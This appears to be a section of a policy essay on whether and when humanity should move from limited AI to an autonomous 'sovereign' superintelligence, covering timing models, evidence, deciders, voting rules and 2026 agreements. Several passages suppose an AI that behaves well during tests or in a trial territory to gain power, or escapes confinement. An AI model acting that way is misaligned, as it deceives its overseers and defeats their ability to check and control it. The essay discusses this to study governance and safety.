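People can amend a constitution after a bad start. Germany has changed the Basic Law more than 60 times. South Africa's Constitutional Court sent the final text back for corrections before it took effect, and parliament has amended it many times since. A deadline was reasonable for South Africa because it forced the Assembly to finish, and the court and later parliaments could repair the mistakes that haste caused. For a sovereign, a deadline would add to the internal time pressure described in section 7, and people may be unable to repair the result.

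Outside states can also press a temporary government to leave. Foreign sanctions helped bring South Africa's government to negotiate, and the United Nations sent a mission to Nepal to support its peace process. Zulueta-Fülscher lists an outside guarantor, such as the UN or a regional organisation, among the conditions for success. A worldwide halt would have no outside states to apply this pressure. If the governments running it decided to stay in charge, only their own citizens or each other could press them to leave, and a task AI might make that pressure easier to ignore.

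Finally, constitutional designers can learn from earlier failures. Bjørnskov, Voigt and their colleagues compared more than 850 emergencies, and some of the results still surprised them. Zulueta-Fülscher had 30 interim constitutions to study. Nobody has ever launched a sovereign, and if the first launch went wrong, probably no one could try again with better rules. The South African judges knew what a working constitution looked like because other countries already had one, but anyone asked to certify a sovereign would have no such example.

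## Could a sovereign ever be judged safe enough to launch?

Wei Dai thinks MIRI's original project could never have been confident enough in a sovereign's safety to launch one. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Dai argues that some dangers of superintelligence are "illegible", meaning that people have trouble noticing them or explaining them to whoever is in charge. A small team couldn't expect to find them all in time. Even if alignment were easy and there were no hidden traps, the team would have no good way of knowing this, so launching would be reckless. A cautious team would therefore never launch, which would make its plan pointless.

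The argument is about what people can know, not how hard alignment is. Crossing a frozen lake without checking the ice is reckless even if the ice is a metre thick. A two-stage plan gives people much longer to check whether a sovereign is safe, so its second stage depends on whether they could learn enough in that time.

### Could a whole civilisation do better than a small team?

After a successful first stage, thousands of researchers in rival countries could spend generations looking for hidden dangers, with nobody about to overtake them. A team that set out to build a sovereign and never launched it would have achieved little, but a civilisation that never launched one after the first stage would still have ended the acute risk period and kept its limited AI. It could therefore set a very high standard for launching.

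Steve Byrnes, replying to Dai, doubts that a bigger project would do much better. He imagines an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics. He expects it to invent its own theory of ethics, overlook illegible problems, put key staff in a position to seize power, and expose the world to a danger that most people hadn't accepted. He thinks that if it waited for global agreement, someone else would build the AI first. An effective halt would prevent that and remove much of the hurry, but it wouldn't make people better at ethics.

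More reviewers help catch some mistakes but not others. If each of 100 groups has an independent 5 per cent chance of noticing a particular flaw, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.6 per cent. But if one flaw in 20 can be noticed only with an idea that nobody has had yet, about 5 per cent of flaws will survive however many groups there are. More time might help, because someone could have the idea in the next century. Dai's low opinion of human philosophy (section 7) gives little reason to expect fast progress. But Dai also thinks that a civilisation can be bad at philosophy and good at strategy, in which case it would realise that it probably had blind spots and would stop or slow down.

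### When the goal itself is the flaw

Section 2 described a flaw in the parliamentary version of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) that could let a small minority with cruel wishes take the whole future from everyone else. That version starts from a dictator chosen at random, which looks fair because everyone has the same chance of being chosen, and the flaw went unnoticed for years.

Testing the software would not have revealed it, because the software could have worked perfectly. Trials with real people might have missed it too. If 1 per cent of people have such a wish, a trial with 20 randomly chosen people has an 82 per cent chance of including none of them, in which case the parliament would have produced sensible compromises.

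Thomas Cederborg found the flaw with a thought experiment. His post, *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, also describes many modified versions that avoid the flaw by giving each person meaningful influence over whether the AI adopts preferences that refer to her. One reader valued the post partly because this requirement could catch similar bugs in later proposals. So people can find flaws of this kind through thought experiments and can sometimes turn a discovery into a general test, but the test only covers flaws that resemble the one they found.

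Revising a design until nobody can find anything wrong with it would also select for hidden flaws. Arbital warns against taking a dozen tries to define CEV, because the version that finally passed would probably be "the first answer all of whose remaining flaws were hidden". For example, suppose that 40 per cent of designs have a flaw that reviewers can see, 10 per cent have one that they can't, and 50 per cent are sound. If reviewers reject every visible flaw, 10 of every 60 designs that pass will have a hidden one. The review reduces the risk of a flawed design from 50 per cent to about 17 per cent, but repeating the review can't reduce that risk any further.

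People could also look at the AI's predictions of what it would do before letting it act. Arbital explains the drawback by imagining that the ancient Greeks had built a CEV system. If they looked at its predictions, they might be horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle and overrule it, which would defeat its purpose. If they refused to look, they might miss a mistake that destroyed the world. As a compromise, one volunteer could look and answer only "proceed" or "stop". The volunteer might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is "stop", so that nothing else reaches the programmers. But something in the predicted future could still harm or manipulate the volunteer's mind.

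Another of Arbital's safeguards does not rely on human inspectors. The AI would work out what the project's contributors would want and, from that, whether they would approve its plan for humanity. If they would reject it, the AI would consider a version that left out any part of people's wishes that they would pursue without regard for others if they had the power. If the contributors would reject this too, the AI would shut down. This could catch a plan that is wrong because most people's wishes are cruel. It would help much less if the AI extrapolated wishes badly, because the contributors' votes would come from the same faulty process.

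### How long would it be worth waiting?

Each year of the interim gives researchers another chance to find hidden flaws, but the interim could also collapse, or end in a permanent dictatorship. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off. Let *p(t)* be the chance that a launch after *t* years ends in disaster, and let *r* be the fraction of humanity's expected future that is lost with each year of waiting. If a certain success today is worth 1, a launch after *t* years is worth

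(1 − p(t)) × e^(−rt)

and it pays to wait as long as

−p′(t) > r × (1 − p(t)).

The left side is how fast the risk is falling, and the right side is the loss from waiting. Bostrom notes that Binder published a model with a similar rule in 2021.

Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and research can never get it below 5 per cent. The part that research can remove shrinks by about 10 per cent a year, so the risk after t years is p(t) = 0.05 + 0.45 × e^(−0.1t).

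| Share of the future lost per year of waiting | Best time to launch | Risk at that time |
|---|---|---|
| 9 per cent or more | Immediately | 50 per cent |
| 2.5 per cent | After 9 years | 24 per cent |
| 1 per cent | After about 16 years | 14 per cent |
| 0.2 per cent | After 32 years | 7 per cent |
| 0.01 per cent | After 62 years | 5.1 per cent |
| Nothing | Never | Approaches 5 per cent |

Success in the first stage weakens the case for moving to the second. If the interim were perfectly safe, waiting another year would always be slightly better, though the gains would soon become tiny. After 100 years, further research could lower the risk by only 0.002 percentage points. People who had secured the world very well would therefore have little reason to hurry. If their halt were failing, however, they would have a reason to launch a sovereign they knew was quite dangerous.

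Oddly, the model also implies that people should launch earlier if research can do less to reduce the risk, because waiting gains them less. With an annual loss of 0.2 per cent during the interim, raising the lowest achievable risk from 5 to 30 per cent moves the best launch from year 32 to year 27, when the risk would be 31 per cent. Most people would conclude instead that they should not launch at all. The model rules this out by giving the interim no value of its own, so launching at any odds is better than never launching.

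### The case for a short wait

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which section 6 mentioned, comes to much shorter delays than most two-stage plans. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. A patient might wait for a safer operation, but could die of the disease in the meantime. If people now alive have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 after a successful launch, a launch after *t* years gives them an average of

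40 × (1 − e^(−t/40)) + 1,400 × e^(−t/40) × (1 − p(t)).

The first part is the average number of years that people live before the launch. The second is 1,400 years multiplied by the chance of still being alive at the launch and the chance that it succeeds. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, this time with no lower limit. People would live 700 more years on average with an immediate launch and about 810 with a launch after 20 years. The average is highest, at about 910 years, with a launch after 9.4 years, when the risk would still be 19 per cent. Waiting longer would make the launch safer, but about 2.5 per cent of people would die each year before it came.

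This is close to the nine years that the earlier model gives when the loss from waiting is 2.5 per cent a year. Much of the disagreement about when to launch is therefore about the size of that loss.

Bostrom then changes the assumptions one at a time. He discounts future years by 3 per cent annually, makes life after a successful launch twice as good, and gives each extra year of life slightly less value than the one before. The next table shows the best delays for three combinations of starting risk and safety progress.

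| Assumptions | 50 per cent risk, falling 10 per cent a year | 80 per cent risk, falling 1 per cent a year | 50 per cent risk, falling 0.1 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 9.4 years | 14.3 years | None |
| With discounting | 11.3 years | 75.8 years | 142 years |
| Also twice the quality of life | 6.7 years | 27.1 years | None |
| Also diminishing value of extra years | 8.4 years | 31.7 years | 1.9 years |

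The short delays hold up well if safety improves by 10 per cent a year. If it improves much more slowly, the best delay can be anything from nothing to more than a century, depending on assumptions that are largely matters of taste. Discounting has a large effect because, at 3 per cent a year, 1,400 years of life have a present value of only about 33 years, and 40 years have a present value of about 18. The highest risk at which launching immediately is better than never launching therefore falls from 97 per cent to 44 per cent.

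The best launch date also differs between people. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. In his basic formula, with a 50 per cent risk falling by 10 per cent a year, the best launch date is about four months away for people with ten years left to live and about 13 years away for people with 60 years left. He thinks the launch should usually come sooner if policy gives extra weight to the worst off.

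His most direct challenge to a long halt is that he expects a "safety windfall" once a system capable enough to launch exists, because researchers can then examine the actual system and use it to help with their work. In one of his scenarios, the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year for the five years before AGI exists, reaching about 39 per cent. In the 1.3 years after AGI arrives, it falls to about 20 per cent. Progress then slows again, and the best choice is to launch. If people could also choose when AGI arrived, the best choice would be to build it immediately and pause for the same 1.3 years, an approach he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The risk at launch would then be higher, at about 26 per cent.

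If Bostrom is right, most of the time in a halt that keeps everyone far below AGI goes to the least productive kind of safety research. But the rates in his scenario are assumptions, and having the real system to study is dangerous because someone could steal it, it could escape, and its owners could feel strong pressure to use it. A pause at that point also requires a lead over competitors or an agreement with them, and Bostrom thinks any current lead is only a few months. Scher and colleagues suggest a single international project as a way out of their halt. This could combine the two approaches, since the project would build more capable systems after the world had a way to stop rivals.

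In one published reply, *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom finds it alarming that Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to make people care about the far future, now concentrates on people alive today. Bostrom says openly that he has left future generations for later work, but Haggstrom thinks this lets him disown reckless recommendations as merely the result of a calculation. Haggstrom also expects that almost nobody would accept even a 1 per cent risk of everyone dying in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He would want the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and says Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

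Bostrom partly answers the point about preferences. He considers that an old person might prefer a later launch for a grandchild's sake, but thinks this roughly cancels out because young people also care about their parents and grandparents. Concern for people who don't exist yet doesn't cancel out this way. He also says his models don't support any particular policy by themselves, and lists many ways a pause might do harm, such as driving research into secret or military projects.

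How long a delay is worth accepting depends heavily on whether future generations count. According to a footnote in the new paper, his earlier essay *Astronomical Waste* (2003) showed that even very long delays in technology can in theory be best if they lower existential risk. Unlike the new paper, that essay counts everyone who might ever live. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would use up only 1 per cent of that time, so lowering the risk by a single percentage point would justify it. On this view, the deaths during a delay are still terrible, but the chance that the interim ends in a permanent disaster matters most.

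Limited AI could narrow the gap between the two views by curing diseases in the meantime. Bostrom imagines a medical breakthrough that within five years cuts the rate of age-related decline by 90 per cent. People could then wait 50 years for a much safer launch, with a lower risk of death than ten years of waiting carries today. But he also considers a world where mortality drops to its post-launch level as soon as AGI is available. At a 3 per cent discount rate, the best pause in that world is only moderately longer, because people still don't want to postpone the better life that follows a launch. So on his view too, success with limited AI weakens the case for an early launch but doesn't necessarily remove it.

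### The case for never launching

Some people would use the extra time to enjoy limited AI and never build a sovereign. As section 3 described, Aguirre thinks tools can deliver most of the benefits and leaves open whether humanity should ever go further. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* objects to full autonomy itself. Casar and Sanders want a permanent legal ban on superintelligence.

The strength of this position depends on how much a sovereign would add. Let *b* be the value of a lasting world with limited AI, compared with 1 for a successful launch. If that world is stable, launching improves the expected outcome only if 1 − *p*, the chance that the launch succeeds, is greater than *b*. If research can't get the risk below 5 per cent, people should never launch if limited AI provides more than 95 per cent of the benefit. If it provides 90 per cent, launching is slightly better on average,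 but many reasonable people would refuse to risk everything for a modest improvement.

Supporters of never launching can also point out that later generations could reconsider that decision, but could not undo a launch. Some people value having the final say over their own affairs for its own sake. They might turn down even a kind and competent sovereign, just as a country might not want to be governed by a kind and competent foreign power. Someone who favours CEV could answer that the sovereign would step back if people would want that on reflection. But people would then have taken the risk of a launch to get back the final say they already had.

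How much a sovereign would add depends on how far ahead one looks. If the interim has a 0.2 per cent chance each year of ending in permanent disaster, it would last 500 years on average, which is more than enough time for nearly everyone now alive to benefit from better medicine and greater wealth. But if a sovereign could keep humanity safe for most of the next billion years, limited AI would provide only a tiny fraction of the possible benefit. The case for never launching is stronger for people who care mainly about the next few centuries, or who think human institutions could eventually make humanity about as safe as a sovereign would.

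Bostrom worries that a delay might become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. He compares people who think "not today" at each launch date to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. The delay could also become permanent even if people's preferences didn't change as the date approached. Suppose the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, and would personally do best with a launch in a few decades. By then a new group is in charge, which also prefers to wait a few decades. Competition would normally end this kind of delay, but it might not where a single dominant actor or an international body controls the timing, as would be the case after a successful first stage.

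Permanent deferral can also become irreversible. If limited AI provided half the value of a successful sovereign, and the actual risk of launching were only 5 per cent, a ban that nobody could lift would lose humanity about 47 per cent of the value it could expect from a launch (0.45 out of 0.95). That loss is smaller than the loss from a failed launch, and deferral is usually easier to undo, since a later generation can repeal a treaty and train new researchers. It would be harder to undo if an AI enforced the ban whatever later generations wanted. Such an AI would be close to a sovereign, because it would have a standing goal and would overrule people who tried to change it. Anyone who wants to keep the choice open should therefore avoid putting a permanent ban into an AI's goals, and keep some safety research going even if nobody plans to launch.

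### What evidence could lower the risk?

In one of Bostrom's models, researchers run a safety test each time they have cut a system's risk of causing a disaster by another 20 per cent, and the chance of failing equals the risk at the time. A system with an 80 per cent risk will usually fail, but one with a 20 per cent risk will usually pass. He concludes that such tests can tell a clearly terrible system from one that isn't obviously terrible, but usually can't distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent risk. For example, if the risk stayed the same between tests, a system with a 10 per cent risk would pass five in a row 59 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for a system with a 20 per cent risk. Five passes would therefore be only weak evidence that the system was the safer kind.

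These tests are still valuable, because the best choice in the model is to launch sooner after good results and later after bad ones. Bostrom adds that testing helps only if decision-makers are willing to let the results change their plans. The model also assumes that a dangerous system is more likely than a safe one to fail the tests, which may not be true of one that recognises tests and behaves well during them.

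| Evidence | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Years of success with weaker systems | Methods that fail early | Failures that appear only in far more capable systems |
| Study of the system's internal workings | Harmful goals that researchers know how to recognise | Goals in a form that they don't |
| Tests of the finished system in confinement | Obvious misbehaviour | Good behaviour that lasts only as long as the tests |
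| Analysis of the goal by many independent groups | Known kinds of flaw, such as the one Cederborg found | Flaws that depend on an idea nobody has had |
| The system's own predictions of what it would do | Outcomes that people can see are bad | Wrong predictions, and bad outcomes that people find attractive |
| A trial in one place for a limited time | Harm that appears quickly | What the system would do once nobody could stop it |

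Several kinds of evidence together are much better than one, because a flaw would have to escape all of them. People can start analyzing the sovereign's goal now, without a dangerous AI. A trial resembling a real launch, such as putting a sovereign in charge of an island for ten years, could show that it can govern well but not that it would continue to. A system with harmful long-term goals would have every reason to govern the island well if it understood that people would give it more power afterwards.

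Engineers often deal with dangers of this kind by repeating a test many times. To be 95 per cent confident that something fails less than 1 per cent of the time, they need about 300 independent trials without a failure. They could simulate 300 launches, but the system might behave differently in the real one, which would be the first time it had the power to ignore its makers.

Nobody can test in advance how a sovereign's goal would turn out over very long periods. A design might give people excellent lives for 200 years and then lead to disaster, like the sovereign in Cederborg's story that gradually persuades humanity to die out. Researchers can reason about such outcomes and examine predictions, and after centuries of work they might have very good arguments that none will occur. They would still be relying on arguments rather than tests, and whoever approved the launch would be accepting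 the remaining risk for everyone.

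## Who should decide to move from bounded AI to an autonomous superintelligence?

Launching a sovereign would expose everyone, including people who had never heard of the plan, to whatever risk the research had failed to remove. Most of the plans in section 3 are vague about who would apply their exit conditions, and some have no exit conditions. The possible deciders range from the company that builds the system to a vote of all humanity, and each would probably go wrong in a different way.

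### Seven possible deciders

By default, the developer decides. Yudkowsky's 2004 plan left the launch to the project's programmers, who would at least understand the system better than any outsider. Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely also relies on the developer's judgement, since Anthropic would be assessing its own work. Another problem is that several companies may be able to launch. Suppose five have similar systems, all unsafe, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that its own is ready. The chance that at least one launches is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for all of them, which Bostrom and others call the unilateralist's curse.

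A government can overrule a company, and in a democracy voters can replace the government. In their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose a federal agency that would enforce a permanent ban and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone built anyway. Only a later Congress could reopen the question. But a state that allowed a launch would be deciding for foreigners as well as its own citizens. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people. If it launched an autonomous superintelligence with a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths would be about 820 million, only about 35 million of them American. *The perpetual technological cage*, an essay in favour of a prohibition, argues that without a global consensus everyone would share the risks but not the benefits.

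A treaty body would spread the decision more widely. The Executive Council that Scher and colleagues propose would start with the United States and China, which together have about a fifth of the world's population, and either could block a change. The council could fail through deadlock, or because one government agrees to a launch in return for a concession on trade or territory, which has nothing to do with whether the system is safe.

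Experts could judge the evidence better than diplomats. The ban bill includes an advisory board of experts, and in 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI, which assesses evidence but doesn't prescribe policy. But the right kind of expertise may not exist yet. Common Dreams reports that Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, object to approving AI models case by case. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell what dangers a model may pose in future, so companies might carry on dangerously with official approval. South Africa's constitutional judges, by contrast, could read the whole text they had to certify. Even if experts knew that the risk was 1 per cent, someone would still have to decide whether that was acceptable.

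A referendum would put that question to the people who bear the risk. Haggstrom wants the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and Cederborg uses a referendum in one of his scenarios. But voters would have to rely on others to explain the evidence. About three in ten people are under 18 and presumably could not vote, and future generations could not vote either. A majority that expected to shrink might also approve a launch early, as section 7 described.

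Dai, Yudkowsky and Soares hope that enhanced humans would notice flaws that everyone else had missed (section 6). But if the enhanced humans' reasoning were far beyond other people's, nobody else could check it, and the public would be trusting them for much the same reasons it would have to trust a sovereign.

AI advisers could help people make this decision. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Dai suggests that improving AI's strategic competence may be extremely important, although it could also help people do harm. MacAskill would let AI supply moral arguments while people judged them. An adviser could compare thousands of designs, but people would be least able to check its advice on whether to launch something more capable than the adviser. Several governments that consulted the same model could also make the same mistake, each believing that the others had confirmed its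 view.

People could also combine these deciders, giving several of them a veto and none of them the power to launch alone. Experts could then reject a popular design with a known flaw, and voters could refuse a risk that experts found tolerable. The disadvantage is that any one of them could block a good launch. Someone who thinks a wrong refusal does much less harm than a wrong launch should accept that, but Bostrom might not, because he counts the deaths during each year of waiting.

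### The two conditions of the Statement on Superintelligence

The most widely supported answer combines experts and the public. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Aguirre co-founded, organised the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The signatories want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and to lift the ban only once scientists broadly agree that the work can go ahead "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the full text.

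The Statement doesn't specify how to measure a scientific consensus. Suppose 900 of 1,000 experts surveyed put the risk of disaster below 1 per cent, but the other 100 had found a specific flaw that nobody could fix. The majority would be wrong, despite what looked like a broad consensus. A sensible test would consider both how many experts agreed and whether any serious objection remained unanswered. Someone would also have to choose the experts. Many of the best informed would work for organisations that wanted to launch, and some of the most worried might have left the field.

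The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is a partial precedent. It reviews thousands of studies, and governments approve its summary for policymakers line by line. The panel took decades to reach its present confidence about warming, even though warming was already happening and scientists could measure it. Before the first launch of an autonomous superintelligence, scientists would have nothing comparable to measure.

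The word "controllably" is also ambiguous. It could mean that people must stay in control of the finished system, which would rule out any sovereign in this report's sense, because a sovereign acts without instructions. Or it could mean only that developers must carry out the work in a controlled way, in which case a sovereign might qualify. People who signed the same sentence may therefore disagree about whether it permits a second stage at all.

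If the move needs public support, it matters how that support is counted. The ten most populous countries have about 57 per cent of the world's people, so nearly nine in ten of their people could form a global majority on their own. If every country counted equally, states with a few thousand citizens would have as much say as India. Switzerland handles a smaller version of this problem by requiring a majority of voters and a majority of cantons to approve changes to its constitution. A similar global rule would be fairer, but many people live in countries where they can't vote freely.

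Polling so far has measured support for strict conditions on building superintelligence, but not whether people would think a particular system had met them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reports that the organisers' polling found 64 per cent agreement with the Statement's position and 5 per cent support for the status quo. A campaign group chose the questions, so an independent survey would be more convincing. The same people might also answer very differently after 20 years in which limited AI had cured several cancers.

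The Statement names no one to judge whether its conditions are met. In practice, whoever enforced the prohibition could veto lifting it. If one government announced that both conditions were met and another disagreed, the text wouldn't help them settle the disagreement.

Both conditions, scientific consensus and public support, could plausibly be met for a superintelligence that people could inspect, correct and switch off. Scientific consensus on a sovereign looks much harder to reach, for the reasons in section 9, and public support might come first. Scientists who still had doubts would then face voters who wanted the benefits. People who never want a sovereign may be content with conditions nobody can meet, but others will look for a way around them and may say the conditions were unreasonable from the start.

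### A small group that does not ask

Nate Soares has often heard people object that a small part of humanity shouldn't get so much control over the future. He agrees that a healthy, competent worldwide collaboration would be better. Since there isn't one, he thinks the responsibility falls on whoever can prevent the catastrophe, and he doubts that a committee would do it well.

But Soares doesn't think this group should decide what the future looks like. He thinks it should end the acute risk period and the time pressure that comes with it, avoid making lasting decisions in a hurry, and leave the larger question to some process that lets people's morals keep improving. He says it would have been tragic if the Romans had locked in their values permanently 2,000 years ago, and he would be just as opposed to locking in today's values or his own.

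He gives several reasons to expect this to go well. Once nobody could destroy the world, people could take as long as they needed. A group that had aligned a powerful AI would already have shown unusual competence and sanity. Most people would do worse by their own standards if they locked in their present opinions. As far as he knew, all serious alignment researchers were trying to keep their own preferences out of the result. The last point is weak evidence about the future, because the first people with the power to act may be company executives or army officers who have never thought about it.

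Dai objects that most people, if they had known about MIRI's original plan, would not have trusted MIRI or any similar group to carry it out. The group would have had to break ethical rules that most people accept. Dai sees this as the same argument behind the Statement's conditions. Good intentions don't answer it, because the people affected could not confirm those intentions or refuse the plan.

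Soares has a better case in an emergency. A doctor may operate on an unconscious patient who would otherwise die, but must ask permission for the next operation once the patient is awake. If a small group really was the last chance to prevent extinction, most people would probably forgive it for not asking first. Once the danger had passed, the group could ask, so the emergency would no longer excuse a launch without consent. Soares's own advice not to rush also supports waiting for consent. But the group itself judges whether there is an emergency and whether anyone else will act, and a group that wants to act has an incentive to conclude that there is an emergency and that no one else will.

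Leaving the future open isn't entirely neutral either. One reader strongly agreed with Soares but struggled with the thought that a free future might still contain torture. This reader most dreaded being offered a button that would end suffering but also lock in their own view of a good life. A group that refused to press such a button would be making a moral choice for everyone, though later generations could reconsider it.

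### Asking again and again

Suppose the interim institutions hold a vote every year on whether to launch an autonomous superintelligence. After a no, people can still vote yes the next year, but they cannot reverse a launch. If a launch would be a mistake throughout the next 50 years, and each vote has a 2 per cent chance of approving it anyway, the chance that all 50 votes reject it is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. A 2 per cent risk at each vote therefore becomes about a 64 per cent chance of a mistaken launch over the 50 years.

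The voting rules greatly affect the chance of a mistaken launch. To compare required majorities, suppose that support for such a launch averages 30 per cent and varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 9.7 points. Support would then exceed half in about 2 per cent of years.

| Rule | Chance of a mistaken launch within 50 years |
|---|---|
| Yearly vote, simple majority | 64 per cent |
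| Vote every five years | 18 per cent |
| Vote every ten years | 10 per cent |
| Yearly vote, but a second vote ten years later must confirm it | About 2 per cent |
| Yearly vote, 60 per cent majority | 5 per cent |
| Yearly vote, two-thirds majority | 0.4 per cent |

The table assumes that each vote is independent, which is unrealistic because mostly the same people would be voting, with much the same information. Dependence between votes could make a mistake less likely than the table suggests. If voters had good reasons to refuse and kept them, 50 votes would be little more dangerous than one. But dependence could also defeat the safeguards. If a faulty safety analysis made the first vote go wrong and nobody had corrected it ten years later, the second could easily go wrong too. If the second vote confirmed half of all mistaken approvals, the risk under that rule would be about 33 per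 cent instead of 2 per cent.

A crisis could make a two-thirds rule much less safe. Suppose that about once in 25 years, a war scare or a rumour of a secret project raises average support for a launch to 60 per cent. Support would then pass two-thirds in about a quarter of those crises, and the chance of a mistaken launch within 50 years would rise from 0.4 to 39 per cent. A second vote ten years later would help, because the scare would probably be over by then. An interim government would want both safeguards, because separate votes protect mainly against temporary panic and high majorities mainly against ordinary swings of opinion. Neither would help much against a flaw that all the advisers had missed.

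Supporters of a launch could also choose when to seek a vote. Irish voters rejected the European Union's Nice Treaty in 2001 and accepted it in a second referendum in 2002, and the same happened with the Lisbon Treaty in 2008 and 2009. The governments had obtained assurances before each second vote, so voters weren't simply answering the same question twice, but neither treaty went to a third vote after voters accepted it. A minimum period between votes would stop campaigners from seeking one every year until they won.

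These protections would delay a good launch as well as a bad one. If votes were held every 25 years and a sovereign became safe at a random time, the next vote would be 12.5 years away on average. At today's death rate, about 780 million people would die in that time, and a sovereign might have saved many of them. Voters could allow an early vote if researchers had published new evidence, but someone would have to decide what counted as new.

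### Who could decide at the end of 2026

Several recent agreements have "superintelligence" in their names but don't concern the launch of one. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that an executive order that day directed the US government to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows. The Accord therefore covers advanced AI in general. Companies agree to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside evaluator and make an independent board committee responsible for fixing problems. The signatories created no government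 auditor and set no common method of testing. A committee could presumably refuse to release a model, but only for its own company.

The US government does not require developers to ask permission. An executive order of June 2026 lets them voluntarily share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass Congress. Its summary of the bill defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A ban that broad might forbid much of the task-limited AI that a first stage would use.

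Amodei's November proposal would let regulators block a model's training as well as its use if its safeguards didn't match its capabilities, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. But Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI doubts that Anthropic will fight for this. He says the only federal bill the company's lobbyists have supported would have restricted the government's power to block models, except those that posed an imminent threat of catastrophe, Common Dreams reports.

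The same day, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and to raise them as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. They would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its own future. They suggest basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman added that society will have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal doesn't fix the first limit, identify who would check compliance, or set a penalty for breaking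 the rules.

Limits on capability wouldn't necessarily prevent an autonomous superintelligence. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, not whether it has open-ended goals or acts without instructions, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit and still give a system far too much independence. Because the limits depend on human abilities, enhancing people would also raise the limits.

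The European Union has stronger legal powers. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm, and presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall such a model, and to fine one that refuses. But these powers cover only models on the European market. The Act exempts research and development before a model reaches that market, and AI used only for military or national security purposes. A foreign developer that launched an autonomous superintelligence without offering it to Europeans could argue that the Act didn't apply. A developer that had lost control of its system also couldn't carry out a recall order.

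The United States and China have agreed mainly to talk. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that their new dialogue would meet by November. The two countries also discussed a way to notify each other of serious AI incidents, but it was not yet working by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). That accord is about protecting supply chains and preventing technology theft, and China objected to it as a closed group.

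Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen later that month. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put this in a written statement. At the summit Trump called for care with the technology, but he has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

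No public body has a specific mandate to approve or forbid the launch of a superintelligence. The UN Security Council could in principle call a planned launch a threat to international peace and order states to stop it, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto its decisions. A developer prepared to launch without international permission would mainly have to worry about its own government, which might be able to use its general powers to stop the launch if officials found out in time, and about foreign governments willing to use sabotage.
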